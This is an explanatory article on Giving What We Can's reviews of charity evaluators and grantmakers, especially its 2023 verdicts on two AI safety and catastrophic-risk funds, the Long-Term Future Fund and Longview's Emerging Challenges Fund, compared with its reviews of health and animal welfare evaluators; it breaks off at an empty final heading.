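# Giving What We Can's Evaluating the Evaluators project and its verdicts on AI safety funds

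## What does Giving What We Can check when it evaluates an evaluator?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that encourages people to give a meaningful share of their income to highly effective charities and advises them on where to give. Oxford researchers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it in December 2009, according to the University of Oxford (2022). It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its main programme is a lifelong pledge to give at least 10% of one's income. GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations with it each year.

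Since 2023, GWWC's research team has assessed the organisations whose advice GWWC passes on, in a project called "evaluating evaluators". GWWC generally does not study individual charities. Two of the funds it assessed paid for AI safety and other work on global catastrophic risks, which are threats that could kill or harm people worldwide. These were the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, and the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) at Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors. EA Funds has since closed the LTFF, and Longview is closing the ECF. As of late 2026, GWWC has no evaluated replacement for either.

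### From the donor to the grantee

A charity evaluator researches charities and publishes recommendations, which donors may follow or ignore. A grantmaker takes in donors' money and decides who gets it. GWWC calls both "evaluators" because, as *Evaluating Evaluators 2024* (Whitfield, 2024) explains, a grantmaker has to evaluate its applicants to choose among them. Some organisations do both. GiveWell, the best-known evaluator in global health, recommends charities and also runs funds.

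A GWWC donor can pick one of the funds it recommends, or give to one of GWWC's own pooled funds and leave the choice to its researchers. The pooled fund for catastrophic risks is the Risks and Resilience Fund. GWWC decides which evaluators the fund should follow, and those evaluators choose the grantees. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page gives the example of a grant made on Longview's recommendation to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For that grant, donors to the fund rely on GWWC's judgement of Longview as well as Longview's judgement of METR.

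GWWC justifies working only on the second judgement mostly by its limited capacity. The United States alone has more than a million charities, far too many for one research team to evaluate, while GWWC counts just over a dozen impact-focused evaluators and grantmakers. Some of these give different recommendations within the same cause, so anyone who follows their advice has to choose between them.

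### Why GWWC stopped relying on reputation

Before 2023 GWWC kept a list of "trusted evaluators". It chose them for their public reputation among organisations that promote effective giving, and because their stated approach seemed to fit its donors' goals. It chose Longview this way in 2022 to manage the grants of a planned fund for donors who preferred larger, more easily understood projects aimed at making the future go well. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, gives Longview's reputation and its fit with the fund as the reasons.

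In November 2022 Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced that it would start checking evaluators. Over 40 organisations and projects then worked publicly on effective giving, and more than 25 of them only raised funds. These fundraisers had no researchers of their own and relied mainly on the evaluators GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. GWWC thought they had very little information for choosing between evaluators. Their decisions seemed to rest on reputation, personal impressions and trust, and sometimes on habit or on not knowing the alternatives.

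Besides improving GWWC's own recommendations, the project aimed to produce findings other fundraisers could use, give evaluators independent feedback on their work, and strengthen the incentive for both new and established evaluators to do that work well.

One commenter on the announcement argued that if evaluators need evaluating, so does GWWC, and it is "turtles all the way down", so the public has to trust somebody at some point. GWWC replied that each layer of evaluation has to be justified by the value it adds. Charities already report on their own impact, but charity evaluators are useful because donors otherwise have little independent information for comparing charities. With many evaluators and fundraisers now operating, a second layer seemed useful too, whereas a third would have at most one organisation to examine. This is a fair answer on whether the work is worth doing, but a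 weaker one on trust, since GWWC's research team had only two people at the time.

### The procedure

GWWC begins with a general list of questions, which Townsend reproduces. Some are about the evaluator's worldview, including whose interests it counts and how heavily, what it regards as a benefit, and what kinds of evidence it prefers. The rest are about the quality of its work, including whether it aims at the highest-impact opportunities, whether its methods are suited to finding them, and whether it has the staff and expertise to apply those methods. The list also covers conflicts of interest and candour with the public, as well as specific points such as how many charities drop out at each stage of selection and whether anyone checks what a grant led to. The researchers did not expect to answer every question. They used the list to write a first request for information, much of it private,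 such as records of the reasoning behind grants, scoring sheets and internal process documents.

Giving What We Can picks out the cruxes from the information it receives, meaning the questions whose answers would change its decision. Its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* page quotes one from the review of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund: do the fund's review and grading processes "look like they are tracking marginal cost-effectiveness"? Marginal cost-effectiveness is how much good the next dollar would do, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. If a fund scores its applications and pays for them from the top down, an extra donation goes to the applications just below the old cut-off. If the scores track good done per dollar, the donation funds the best remaining applications. If the scores track something else, such as how well an application reads, the fund may be a poor place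 for new money even if some of its past grants were excellent.

In the third step, GWWC shows the cruxes to the evaluator and asks whether they are the right ones. In some cases, this has led GWWC to change them. Since 2024 it has also consulted outside experts at this step. In 2023 it consulted them only once a draft was ready, and Townsend wrote that he would have liked their input earlier.

The researchers then investigate, asking further questions and sharing their thinking with the evaluator as they go, until they believe they can justify a decision. One example is Whitfield's 2024 review of Movement Grants, a programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators. In 2023, GWWC had worried that the programme gave too much weight to whether other funders of animal advocacy neglected a country, and too little to the quality of the application. Whitfield tested this in three ways.

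- The scoring formula came first. Neglectedness made up 13% of one component, and that component made up about a quarter of the final score, so its weight in the total was only around 3%. Reviewers did not follow the total rigidly in any case.
- Next came the pattern of grants. Projects in sub-Saharan Africa, where some of the grants that had most worried GWWC went, received 33% of the money in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Whitfield counted this as weak-to-moderate evidence of improvement, because statistics of this kind cannot show that the new weighting is right.
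- Last, and most directly, he looked at the 2024 grants themselves and at the reasoning behind several of them. He found no particularly concerning cases of the small, local grants without a long-term plan that had caused the trouble before.

He concluded that the issue no longer counted against the programme in a comparison with the animal fund GWWC already recommended.

GWWC says its principles are usefulness, transparency and justifiability, which it puts ahead of covering everything or treating every evaluator alike. It may stop a review early, as it did in 2023 with the Happier Lives Institute, which rates charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. Finishing that review did not seem worth the effort. GWWC does not score evaluators on a common scale, so readers cannot compare two reports to see which organisation did better. Whitfield also warns that the focus on cruxes makes each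 report concentrate more on an evaluator's weak points.

### The bar, and how it changed

GWWC originally planned to pass an evaluator if it "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities" on some sufficiently plausible worldview. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet this standard if it were taken literally. Townsend explains in a footnote that GWWC had meant a looser standard, under which no other option GWWC had evaluated was clearly better, based on what could be expected in advance.

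The looser version is much easier to pass. A fund's result now depends partly on who else GWWC has examined, and an unclear comparison counts in the fund's favour. The 2022 announcement referred to evaluators that "meet a certain quality standard", which suggests a fixed threshold. In November 2023, the research team said in answer to public questions that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best on offer even if the team "weren't particularly impressed by the quality of the work". If a cause had only one evaluator, it might only have to do well enough that giving through it was still the best option on some plausible worldview.

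Whitfield's 2024 report has the fullest statement of the rule, which depends on whether GWWC already relies on an evaluator in the same cause. If it does, GWWC compares the new evaluator's marginal grants or recommendations with those of the existing one. The new evaluator doesn't have to be better; in the Movement Grants review, finding no justifiable difference was enough for GWWC to recommend both. If GWWC doesn't yet rely on an evaluator in that cause, the new one must plausibly offer opportunities that are among the best for its stated worldview, compared with anything else donors can easily reach. Giving What We Can's 2026 *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes the question as whether an evaluator is among the most cost-effective places to give within a cause area, and notes that the answer can be no.

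In these formulas, "worldview" means a donor's values and starting assumptions, such as how much animals or future generations count. GWWC makes recommendations in three areas (global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks) and, according to its *Our Research & Approach*, takes no view on which of them does the most good. It compares evaluators only within their own area. GWWC still has to decide which worldviews are plausible enough to serve. When asked about this in 2023, the team acknowledged that it had no strong justification and relied on a subjective judgement that drew on other organisations' research. The team member who answered would probably have given all of his own donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but he thought it wrong to build that preference into advice for donors who see things differently.

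### What a missing recommendation means

GWWC recommends a fund only when it can justify the recommendation, so a fund or programme may be missing from its list for several reasons. GWWC does not recommend Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund because it has never evaluated the fund. In 2024 it dropped an animal charity's campaign programme because the evidence had gone out of date, and GWWC's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* page stresses that the decision did not reflect a lower opinion of the work.

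GWWC returned to the Happier Lives Institute in 2025 and decided "not (yet)" to rely on it. GWWC acknowledged in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* that, on the institute's own worldview, its charities might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's, but was unsure whether its process would reliably find such charities. In a reply beneath *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, the institute said that being compared directly with the leader of its field was a high hurdle. It also welcomed the evaluation as a push towards improvements, many of which it had already planned. This is some evidence that evaluators find the feedback useful, though the institute hopes to pass next time and so has a reason to speak well of the process.

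Donors can also use GWWC's donation platform to give to "supported programs", which GWWC hosts without recommending. GWWC says it is highly confident that its recommendations rest on the best research it has evaluated in each cause. It is not as confident that the options it left out do less good.

### Who gets evaluated, and for how long

GWWC's verdicts depend heavily on which evaluators it compares. In 2023 it surveyed 16 effective giving organisations, mostly national fundraisers, on which evaluations would help them most. It also considered where its own donors were giving and which evaluators it had trusted before, and it chose two evaluators per cause so that it could compare them. Donors had been giving more to the LTFF than to the other catastrophic-risk options. Six of the 16 organisations named Longview when GWWC asked which evaluator they did not yet rely on but would consider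 after a good review. Only the Happier Lives Institute was named more often. For these reasons, GWWC chose the LTFF and Longview over Founders Pledge's fund.

| Round | Evaluators | Researcher-days per organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GiveWell; Happier Lives Institute (not completed); EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund; Animal Charity Evaluators; LTFF; ECF | about 10 |
| 2024 | Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund; Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants; Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations | about 10 |
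| 2025 | GiveWell; Happier Lives Institute | about 20 |

Ten researcher-days is two people working for a week, and only part of that time went into the evaluation itself. Much of the rest went into planning, internal discussion and correspondence with the evaluators. In 2024 GWWC added another criterion for choosing subjects, which was how likely it was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available. This criterion would tend to favour causes with plenty of evidence, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 round included a fund for catastrophic risks.

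### Limits that GWWC acknowledges

GWWC lists a shortage of time and incomplete coverage among its limitations. It has not yet looked at every promising evaluator, and it has not covered some causes, such as climate change, at all. Its researchers generally lacked deep expertise in the fields concerned. They tried to make up for this by consulting outsiders and focusing on parts of grantmaking that need less specialist knowledge, but some judgements, such as how good a particular grant was, still required that expertise.

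Conflicts of interest were common, and GWWC thinks them nearly unavoidable in such a small field. GWWC had started the ECF and written the fund's public reports, and it gave up that role partway through evaluating it. Many evaluators had never prepared for outside scrutiny, so GWWC's researchers did not always see everything relevant. They also couldn't publish some of what they did see because it was confidential. Townsend accepts that readers of his report on the ECF still have to trust GWWC's judgement "to a significant extent".

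The state of evaluation in each field also limits how good the recommendations can be. GWWC has less confidence in its animal welfare recommendations than in those for global health, where the evidence is stronger. Townsend writes that on catastrophic risks, experts often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm, direct feedback on results is hard to find, and there is no widely agreed measure of success.

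## What did it conclude about the two funds that pay for AI safety work?

In November 2023 Giving What We Can recommended both funds, which it then called "top-rated", and decided to split the money in its new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It had found no clear, justifiable reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one than at the other, but it was more impressed with how Longview worked. It thought the LTFF had good applicants and a sound basic way of choosing among them, but was struggling to keep up with a large rise in applications.

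### The two funds in 2023

The LTFF gave small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, and took applications from anyone at any time. Its departing chair, Asya Bergal, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it funded 263 of 878 applications in the year to March 2023, for about $9.1 million. The average grant was about $35,000. The fund's managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

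Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, gave the reasoning behind some of the fund's AI safety grants, including these three:

- SERI MATS received $316,000 for an eight-week programme pairing newer researchers with established ones in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. At the time, newcomers had few other ways to try this research.
- The fund approved $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher it had supported before. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grant, disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. He backed Turner anyway, because the work was good enough to suggest that Habryka had been at least partly wrong about them.
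- Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study the inner workings of a type of AI model. The manager, Thomas Larsen, thought a job at an AI safety organisation would generally be more productive and encouraged Bloom to apply for some, but those jobs were hard to get.

The ECF was much younger and had announced only nine grants. It began in 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, named after the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. It favoured projects that were easy to understand and organisations that would benefit from having many donors. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) describes a first round of grants totalling $175,000, of which $70,000 went to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, largely for graduate students and other researchers.

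The second round totaled $562,000. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) lists $220,000 for ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities before their release. Another $110,000 went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard for interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally. Over the two rounds, AI work received $400,000 of $737,000, or 54%. Most of the rest went to work on pandemics and nuclear war. The fund took its current name in November 2023, and Townsend stressed that its grantmaking would not materially change.

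### A busy fund with little staff time

GWWC's case for the LTFF rested partly on its room for funding, meaning its capacity to spend more money well. The fund's process for choosing grants helps show how much room it had. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add their scores, and the fund approved applications whose average passed a threshold. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that the threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023. Applications had improved and multiplied while donations had fallen.

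Zhang and Parikh also made up representative grants to show what more money would buy. With $5 million over six months, the fund could return to a threshold of 2.5 and might pay $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. With $10 million, it would have its lowest threshold ever and might pay for a student to present an alignment paper that the fund's managers did not think particularly impactful.

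In mid-2023 it had far less money than that. It had just under $1 million in reserve, had been spending about that much each month, and had put on hold the bottom 40% or so of the grants above its threshold. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a fundraising appeal for the LTFF and a sister fund, quotes Lawrence Chan, who had reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them. All of this comes from people raising money for the fund, but it supports GWWC's view that extra donations would have gone to projects the managers rated well.

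It is less clear whether those ratings tracked cost-effectiveness. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would pass the threshold, and scored the obvious cases loosely. The loose scoring matters less for an extra donation, because scores were most precise near the threshold. But few scores were based on an explicit estimate of how much good a grant would do. In the discussion beneath *Long-Term Future Fund*, a copy of the April 2023 grant report, one manager guessed that the fund made such estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another more often compared an application with a typical grant that was only just worth making.

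Giving What We Can found two main weaknesses: the fund replied slowly and kept thin records of why it had made its grants. It wanted the fund to record more reasoning, and for that reasoning to be better and more diverse. It attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty expanding its grantmaking capacity, and Bergal's account supports this. By 2022–23 the fund was making almost eight times as many grants as in 2020, when it made 34 from 211 applications. The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time.

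Bergal took much of the blame. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which she believed had brought in good projects that other funders missed. The change also left part-time managers with many separate deadlines and no formal boss. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropic arm had been a major funder in the field, collapsed in November 2022, which brought more applications and made each decision harder. By 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second check. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

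The LTFF's public reporting also suffered, as Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on grants so that managers could keep up with applications. The April 2023 report covers 327 grants but has longer explanations for only about 15. The fund also let recipients stay out of its public reports, and 52 recipients, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, did so. A commenter on GWWC's announcement objected that the fund explained only a tiny minority of its grants and published almost no follow-up on their results.

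Bergal had no particular reason to think that the overload had made the grants worse, and said that her criticisms were mostly about how the fund treated applicants. The share of applications it funded rose from 16% in 2020 to 30% in the year to March 2023, which could mean better applicants, more money or less careful selection. The fund later became stricter. It estimated that the threshold it adopted in late 2022 would have excluded 28% of its earlier grants that year, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that it accepted only 19% of applications in those eleven months.

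A former manager who commented on Bergal's post was more worried. The commenter said that managers had so little time that they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. If that is right, the fund could have had excellent applicants, as GWWC found, and still missed some of the best ones.

### What GWWC saw at Longview

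Longview gave GWWC some private information on every ECF grant. For several grants, this was nearly all of Longview's internal case for funding them. For the others, GWWC saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some considerations. GWWC also received part or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, Longview's process documents, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. Longview withheld some sensitive details.

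Townsend was surprised by how large Longview's network was and how actively Longview used it to find projects. Longview had even helped create some of them. For each grant, staff set out how the project was supposed to reduce risk, what might go wrong, what advisers thought, and whether someone else would pay. They then roughly ranked the available options and funded the top ones, unless it seemed better to save the money or pass the project to another funder.

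Townsend described two grants in some detail, without naming the recipients. One was an ECF grant in a technical field, which another funder had referred to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom he considered among the best-qualified people it could have asked. It also checked references for the staff and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but he had no direct experience of the field and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

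The other was an older Longview grant from outside the ECF, to an organisation GWWC already knew, so GWWC could judge more for itself. Longview had discussed its conflicts of interest, reviewed the organisation's own impact evaluation and considered why past success might not continue. But its remarks on the staff were entirely positive, which struck Townsend as one-sided. Longview had also forecast what the organisation would achieve, but never checked those forecasts comprehensively. GWWC therefore checked them using public information and found that the organisation had performed as well as predicted or better.

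Other files were less thorough. At least one had very little on how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when considering whether to renew a grant. The amount of written reasoning varied a lot, although larger grants tended to have more. Longview may not have shared everything it had written.

GWWC also noticed that Longview had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar for funding. Longview replied that setting and updating a bar would take time away from finding and assessing grants. It said it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and would reconsider if the number grew. Townsend was persuaded that this approach might be right for Longview. The LTFF had a greater need for a common scale because it had hundreds of applications and many part-time managers.

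The remaining criticism was of the public grant reports, which GWWC wrote itself. They left out the case against each grant, although Longview's internal files almost always contained one. The August 2023 entry on ARC Evals, for example, describes the organisation's plan, early successes and need for money, but gives no reason for doubt. The LTFF published less, but what it published was more balanced. When Parikh explained a $72,827 grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop in Japan, he set out his concerns about the company and estimated that they cut the grant's cost-effectiveness by about three-quarters.

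### From good process to good grants

GWWC's evidence was mostly about how the funds made decisions. GWWC concluded that Longview's grants were "plausibly highly cost-effective" because Longview's procedures looked sensible and it seemed to follow them in the files GWWC read. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger one.

Townsend describes only one check on results in any detail, the one on the older grant. The organisation met Longview's forecasts, which is some evidence that Longview judges people and plans well, but this does not show that the work made a catastrophe less likely. It was also a single grant, made several years earlier. GWWC saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and then not funded it, which makes Longview's selection process hard to assess.

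The LTFF's results are even harder to infer from its process, because GWWC thought the fund's records of its reasoning needed significant improvement. Bergal listed several past grants she considered "great", including SERI MATS, but she picked them herself from a much longer list. When readers asked how many recipients of skill-building grants had gone on to useful work, a manager said that light internal checks were encouraging and that the fund was working on fuller evaluations, though it had not yet published any.

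There is still a case for relying on process. Longview describes its approach as "hits-based", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. A handful of results from such grants is weak evidence of whether the grantmaker chose well, and many of the projects were too new to have results. Reading the files was worthwhile because a careless process would have been a good reason to reject a fund, but it was much less useful for deciding between two funds that had both passed. Townsend wanted a future evaluation to look at more of the ECF's best past grants.

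In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can declines to extend its 2023 conclusion to the LTFF's successor, because the successor has new managers and a verdict on process also depends on the people who carry it out.

### GWWC's stake in the result

GWWC was judging a fund it had created and publicised. By August 2023 the fund had raised over $750,000 from 598 donors, and a bad verdict would have meant telling them that GWWC's own idea had not worked. GWWC disclosed this conflict at the start of its report. When it gave up its role in the fund's communications, Longview became fully responsible for the fund. GWWC also acknowledged that it had been slow to decide whether it was evaluating the ECF alone or all of Longview's grantmaking.

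GWWC had no continuing role after stepping down, but it still had an interest in having been right in 2022. It recommended the ECF partly because the fund's aims closely matched those of the new Risks and Resilience Fund. The match is unsurprising, as GWWC had helped to set both funds' aims. Townsend pointed this out himself and still counted the match in the ECF's favour. However, he does not seem to have started with a bias towards the ECF. When it launched, he suspected that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than a typical ECF grant, but he dropped that view after studying both funds.

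GWWC also shared a legal parent, Effective Ventures, with both funds. GWWC disclosed this but could not end the connection alone. In November 2023 the British charity's trustees decided to make all its projects independent organisations, which Effective Ventures (2023) expected to take one to two years, so the connection still existed during the evaluation. GWWC had three outsiders read a draft of the ECF report, two from Founders Pledge and one from Effective Giving, but they came from the same small field, and Founders Pledge ran a competing fund.

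### Why the money went half and half

| | LTFF | ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to AI | Larger, though managers had no exact breakdown | 54% of the money in the first two rounds |
| Size of grants | About $35,000 on average | $15,000 to $220,000 |
| Usual recipients | Individuals and new or small projects | Larger organisations |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Quality of process, in GWWC's view | More room for improvement | Less room for improvement |
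| Chance that another funder would have paid | Lower | Higher |

The last row concerns fungibility, the extent to which a donation replaces money that another funder would have given anyway. Suppose a charity needs $1 million and a large funder is ready to pay all of it. If the ECF gives $200,000, the large funder pays $800,000 and has $200,000 left for something else, which the ECF's donors have in effect paid for. Longview said openly that many of the ECF's grants would work like this, with the freed money going back to Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, or to the wealthy donors Longview advises.

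This is why GWWC studied Longview's other grants and its dealings with other funders. If the other funders spend the freed money well, ECF donors lose little. Townsend saw many signs that Longview coordinated with them, such as references to agreeing on grant sizes and exchanging internal reasoning, but he had not checked detailed examples directly. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page advises donors to look at Open Philanthropy's grants and consider whether they share Open Philanthropy's values. By 2024 Longview said the ECF's strategy was to support clear opportunities that other philanthropists overlook or are not well placed to fund. Such grants would be less fungible than those GWWC examined in 2023.

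An LTFF donation was more likely to pay for something that would not otherwise have happened. But the LTFF had its own ties to Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. From mid-2023, Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar small donors gave, up to $3.5 million. The value of this match depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money.

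GWWC could not tell from these differences which fund did more good per dollar. It considered Longview's process better but did not think this made its grants more cost-effective. The LTFF could have a weaker process and still do as much good if it funded promising people whom nobody else would. Weighing these advantages would have meant comparing, for example, a year's stipend for a young alignment researcher with a share of METR's payroll, and GWWC had no agreed measure for doing so. The only other options it knew of that were open to ordinary donors were Founders Pledge's fund, which it had not evaluated, and Manifund, a platform on which donors back projects or choose other people to allocate their money.

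GWWC split the money equally because of this uncertainty and because it judged that neither fund would soon run short of good projects. Longview and the LTFF had each shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year, although most of Longview's grantmaking was outside the ECF. If extra money does about the same good at both funds and neither is close to its limit, any split does about as well as any other, so half each is a neutral choice and does not mean GWWC had found the funds equally good. GWWC said it might change the split if its own fund came to supply a large part of either recipient's grantmaking.

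Townsend wrote that the ECF was not an ideal fit for donors who thought additional money should clearly go to one risk, or who expected the best projects to be hard to explain to the public. A donor who cared only about AI safety and was happy to back unknown researchers therefore had some reason to prefer the LTFF, despite its weaker process.

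## Were the AI funds held to the same standard as health and animal funds?

GWWC used the same rule in every cause, but in practice the AI funds faced an easier test. A new evaluator in global health had to match GiveWell, and GWWC could check the new evaluator's calculations. The AI funds had no established evaluator to match and made few numerical estimates that anyone could check. The animal evaluators were in between.

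| Evaluator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Relied on | – | Relied on |
| Happier Lives Institute | Unfinished | – | Not relied on |
| EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | Recommended | – | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants | Not recommended | Recommended | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations | Not relied on | Not relied on | – |
| Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund | – | Not recommended | – |

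A dash means that GWWC did not evaluate the organisation that year.

### Health and animal evaluators

In global health, Giving What We Can could test the numbers directly. In 2023 it found mostly minor problems in the substance of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses and no sign of exaggeration. It also noted how much the analyses depend on subjective judgement, for example when comparing a life saved with a life improved. In 2025 it checked three more pieces of GiveWell's work, including an evaluation of a vitamin A programme, and again found high standards. However, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* acknowledges that the organisation had underestimated how many people would get mosquito nets without the campaigns it supports. Correcting this lowered the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%.

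Giving What We Can tested the Happier Lives Institute with the institute's own assumptions. In 2022 the institute, whose top charities treat depression with talking therapy, had modelled the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity that GiveWell recommends. Giving What We Can reran that model with assumptions from a more recent institute evaluation, and the foundation came out roughly level with the institute's own top choices. The result was highly uncertain, but it weakened the case that the institute's process reliably found charities at least as good as GiveWell's. The institute agreed to fix the inconsistency but still thought there was too little direct evidence to conclude that nets improve wellbeing that much.

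GWWC's case for the Animal Welfare Fund was closer to its case for the AI funds. The fund's recent marginal grants and decision-making looked good enough, it had room for more money, and GWWC knew of no clearly better option. Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations failed twice, because GWWC was not convinced that the evaluator gave enough weight to the scale of a charity's impact or to what an extra donation would pay for. Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) replied that it already considered much of this internally, and that GWWC seemed to have judged its published reviews more than its decisions. It also doubted that any evaluator recommending whole animal charities could satisfy GWWC if GWWC compared it with funds that pay for specific projects.

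GWWC made one exception to its method, for an animal charity. In 2023 it recommended The Humane League's campaigns to get companies to treat chickens better, and assigned them half of its pooled animal fund. It based this on a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators, a referral from Open Philanthropy, and reports from Founders Pledge and the research group Rethink Priorities, without investigating the campaigns itself. GWWC had just decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations in general. The two reports were over four years old, and GWWC expected the current campaigns to be much less cost-effective than the ones the reports covered.

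A commenter on Giving What We Can's announcement asked why it didn't let the Animal Welfare Fund allocate all the money, and suspected it of favouring work that is easy to measure. GWWC replied that some donors trust published evidence more than a grantmaker's judgement, and it wanted to offer them an alternative to the fund. It also admitted to "some implicit measurability bias". GWWC withdrew its recommendation of The Humane League in 2024, when the evidence was out of date and Movement Grants had given GWWC a second option. The Humane League was disappointed but said it understood the decision.

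### Three grants at Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge's health fund often supports young organisations. It made a grant only if a back-of-the-envelope calculation put the value at more than ten times that of giving the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to people in poverty. GWWC examined three of the fund's larger grants, where it expected the work to be more careful than usual. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, summarised the result, and a reader quoted the details in a comment:

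- For one grant, the original estimate was 42 times the value of cash. A re-evaluation for a later grant to the same organisation found an extra zero in one of the inputs. Without it, the estimate fell to 12.
- Another calculation took an effect measured in children above a certain age and applied it to the death rate for all children. Most childhood deaths happen in the first few months of life, so this overstated the impact by about 50%. After GWWC's correction, the grant fell below ten times cash.
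- The remaining calculation assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, with little justification. About six months later, Founders Pledge lowered the figure to 25% without explaining why. Using 25% in the original calculation would have put that grant below the bar as well.

Finding a problem in all three grants is informative, even though the sample is small. If only one in five of the fund's calculations had such problems, three chosen at random would all have them less than 1% of the time. GWWC was also concerned that the senior researcher who ran the fund had left, and that the fund had too little internal review to keep its quality steady.

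GWWC decided not to recommend the fund, although it thought the fund might still be competitive with GiveWell. The reader who had quoted the errors found this hard to believe. Aidan Whitfield replied for GWWC that other inputs might have been cautious enough to compensate for the errors, and that the calculations left out some benefits, such as less illness.

### Why errors favour the grants that get chosen

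A fund is more likely to choose a project if its estimate for that project is too high. So even if overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all the projects the fund considers, they don't across the ones it chooses.

A commenter called Jason illustrated this with an invented fund that considers 100 projects and can pay for 16. Every project is worth about 10 units, but the fund's estimates contain random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. If the error follows a normal distribution, about 16% of the estimates will be more than one standard deviation too high, so the fund chooses projects it estimates at about 13 or more. The top 16% of a normal distribution averages about 1.52 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen projects therefore have an average estimate of 10 + 1.52 × 3, or about 14.6, although they are worth no more than the other 84.

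Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, pointed out that this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, matters less when the projects' true values differ a lot. Suppose those values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7. The top 16 projects have an average estimate of about 20.2 and an average true value of about 18.2. The fund now overstates the value of its choices by about 2 units instead of 4.6, and those choices are much better than the average project.

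Tadepalli added that good estimates use cautious inputs for this reason. Founders Pledge said its estimates did, which is why the spot checks were so damaging. The 35% assumption did not look cautious, and the other two calculations contained obvious mistakes that made the grants look better.

### Had GiveWell become the benchmark?

Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's research director, called GWWC's evaluation very thorough and said he understood the decision. But he doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could pass in global health, because GWWC seemed to be using GiveWell as the benchmark for methods and certainty as well as results. His fund was willing to accept some error because refining an estimate for a $50,000 grant would leave less time to find the next promising organisation. He pointed to several grantees that Founders Pledge had backed before GiveWell or other donors reached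 a similar conclusion.

Rosie Bettle, who had run the fund and since moved to GiveWell, said most or all of the errors were hers. She had treated the calculations as rough aids to quick decisions and expected them to be wrong in both directions. She thought the fund had no clear failures so far, although many grants were too recent to judge. She asked why GWWC gave three early calculations more weight than what had happened after the grants. She also worried that demanding so much rigour would push grantmakers towards large grants and away from small organisations.

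Whitfield replied that GWWC accepted rough calculations and had not marked the fund down for being less detailed than GiveWell. GWWC's concern was that the calculations did not convincingly show that the grants met the fund's own bar, and the fund relied on them to choose grants. GWWC had looked at three grants because it was prepared to tolerate an occasional error. It counted the early successes in the fund's favour, but several were charities from the same incubator, and it expected the supply of those to be limited. It also wasn't sure that a new researcher would repeat the successes.

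GWWC's answer is convincing on the errors, since a misplaced zero is a mistake at any level of rigour. But Lerner had a point about the burden of proof. GWWC recommended Movement Grants because it found no justifiable difference between that fund and the Animal Welfare Fund, yet it did not recommend Founders Pledge's fund because it could not show that the fund matched GiveWell.

### What the AI funds did not have to show

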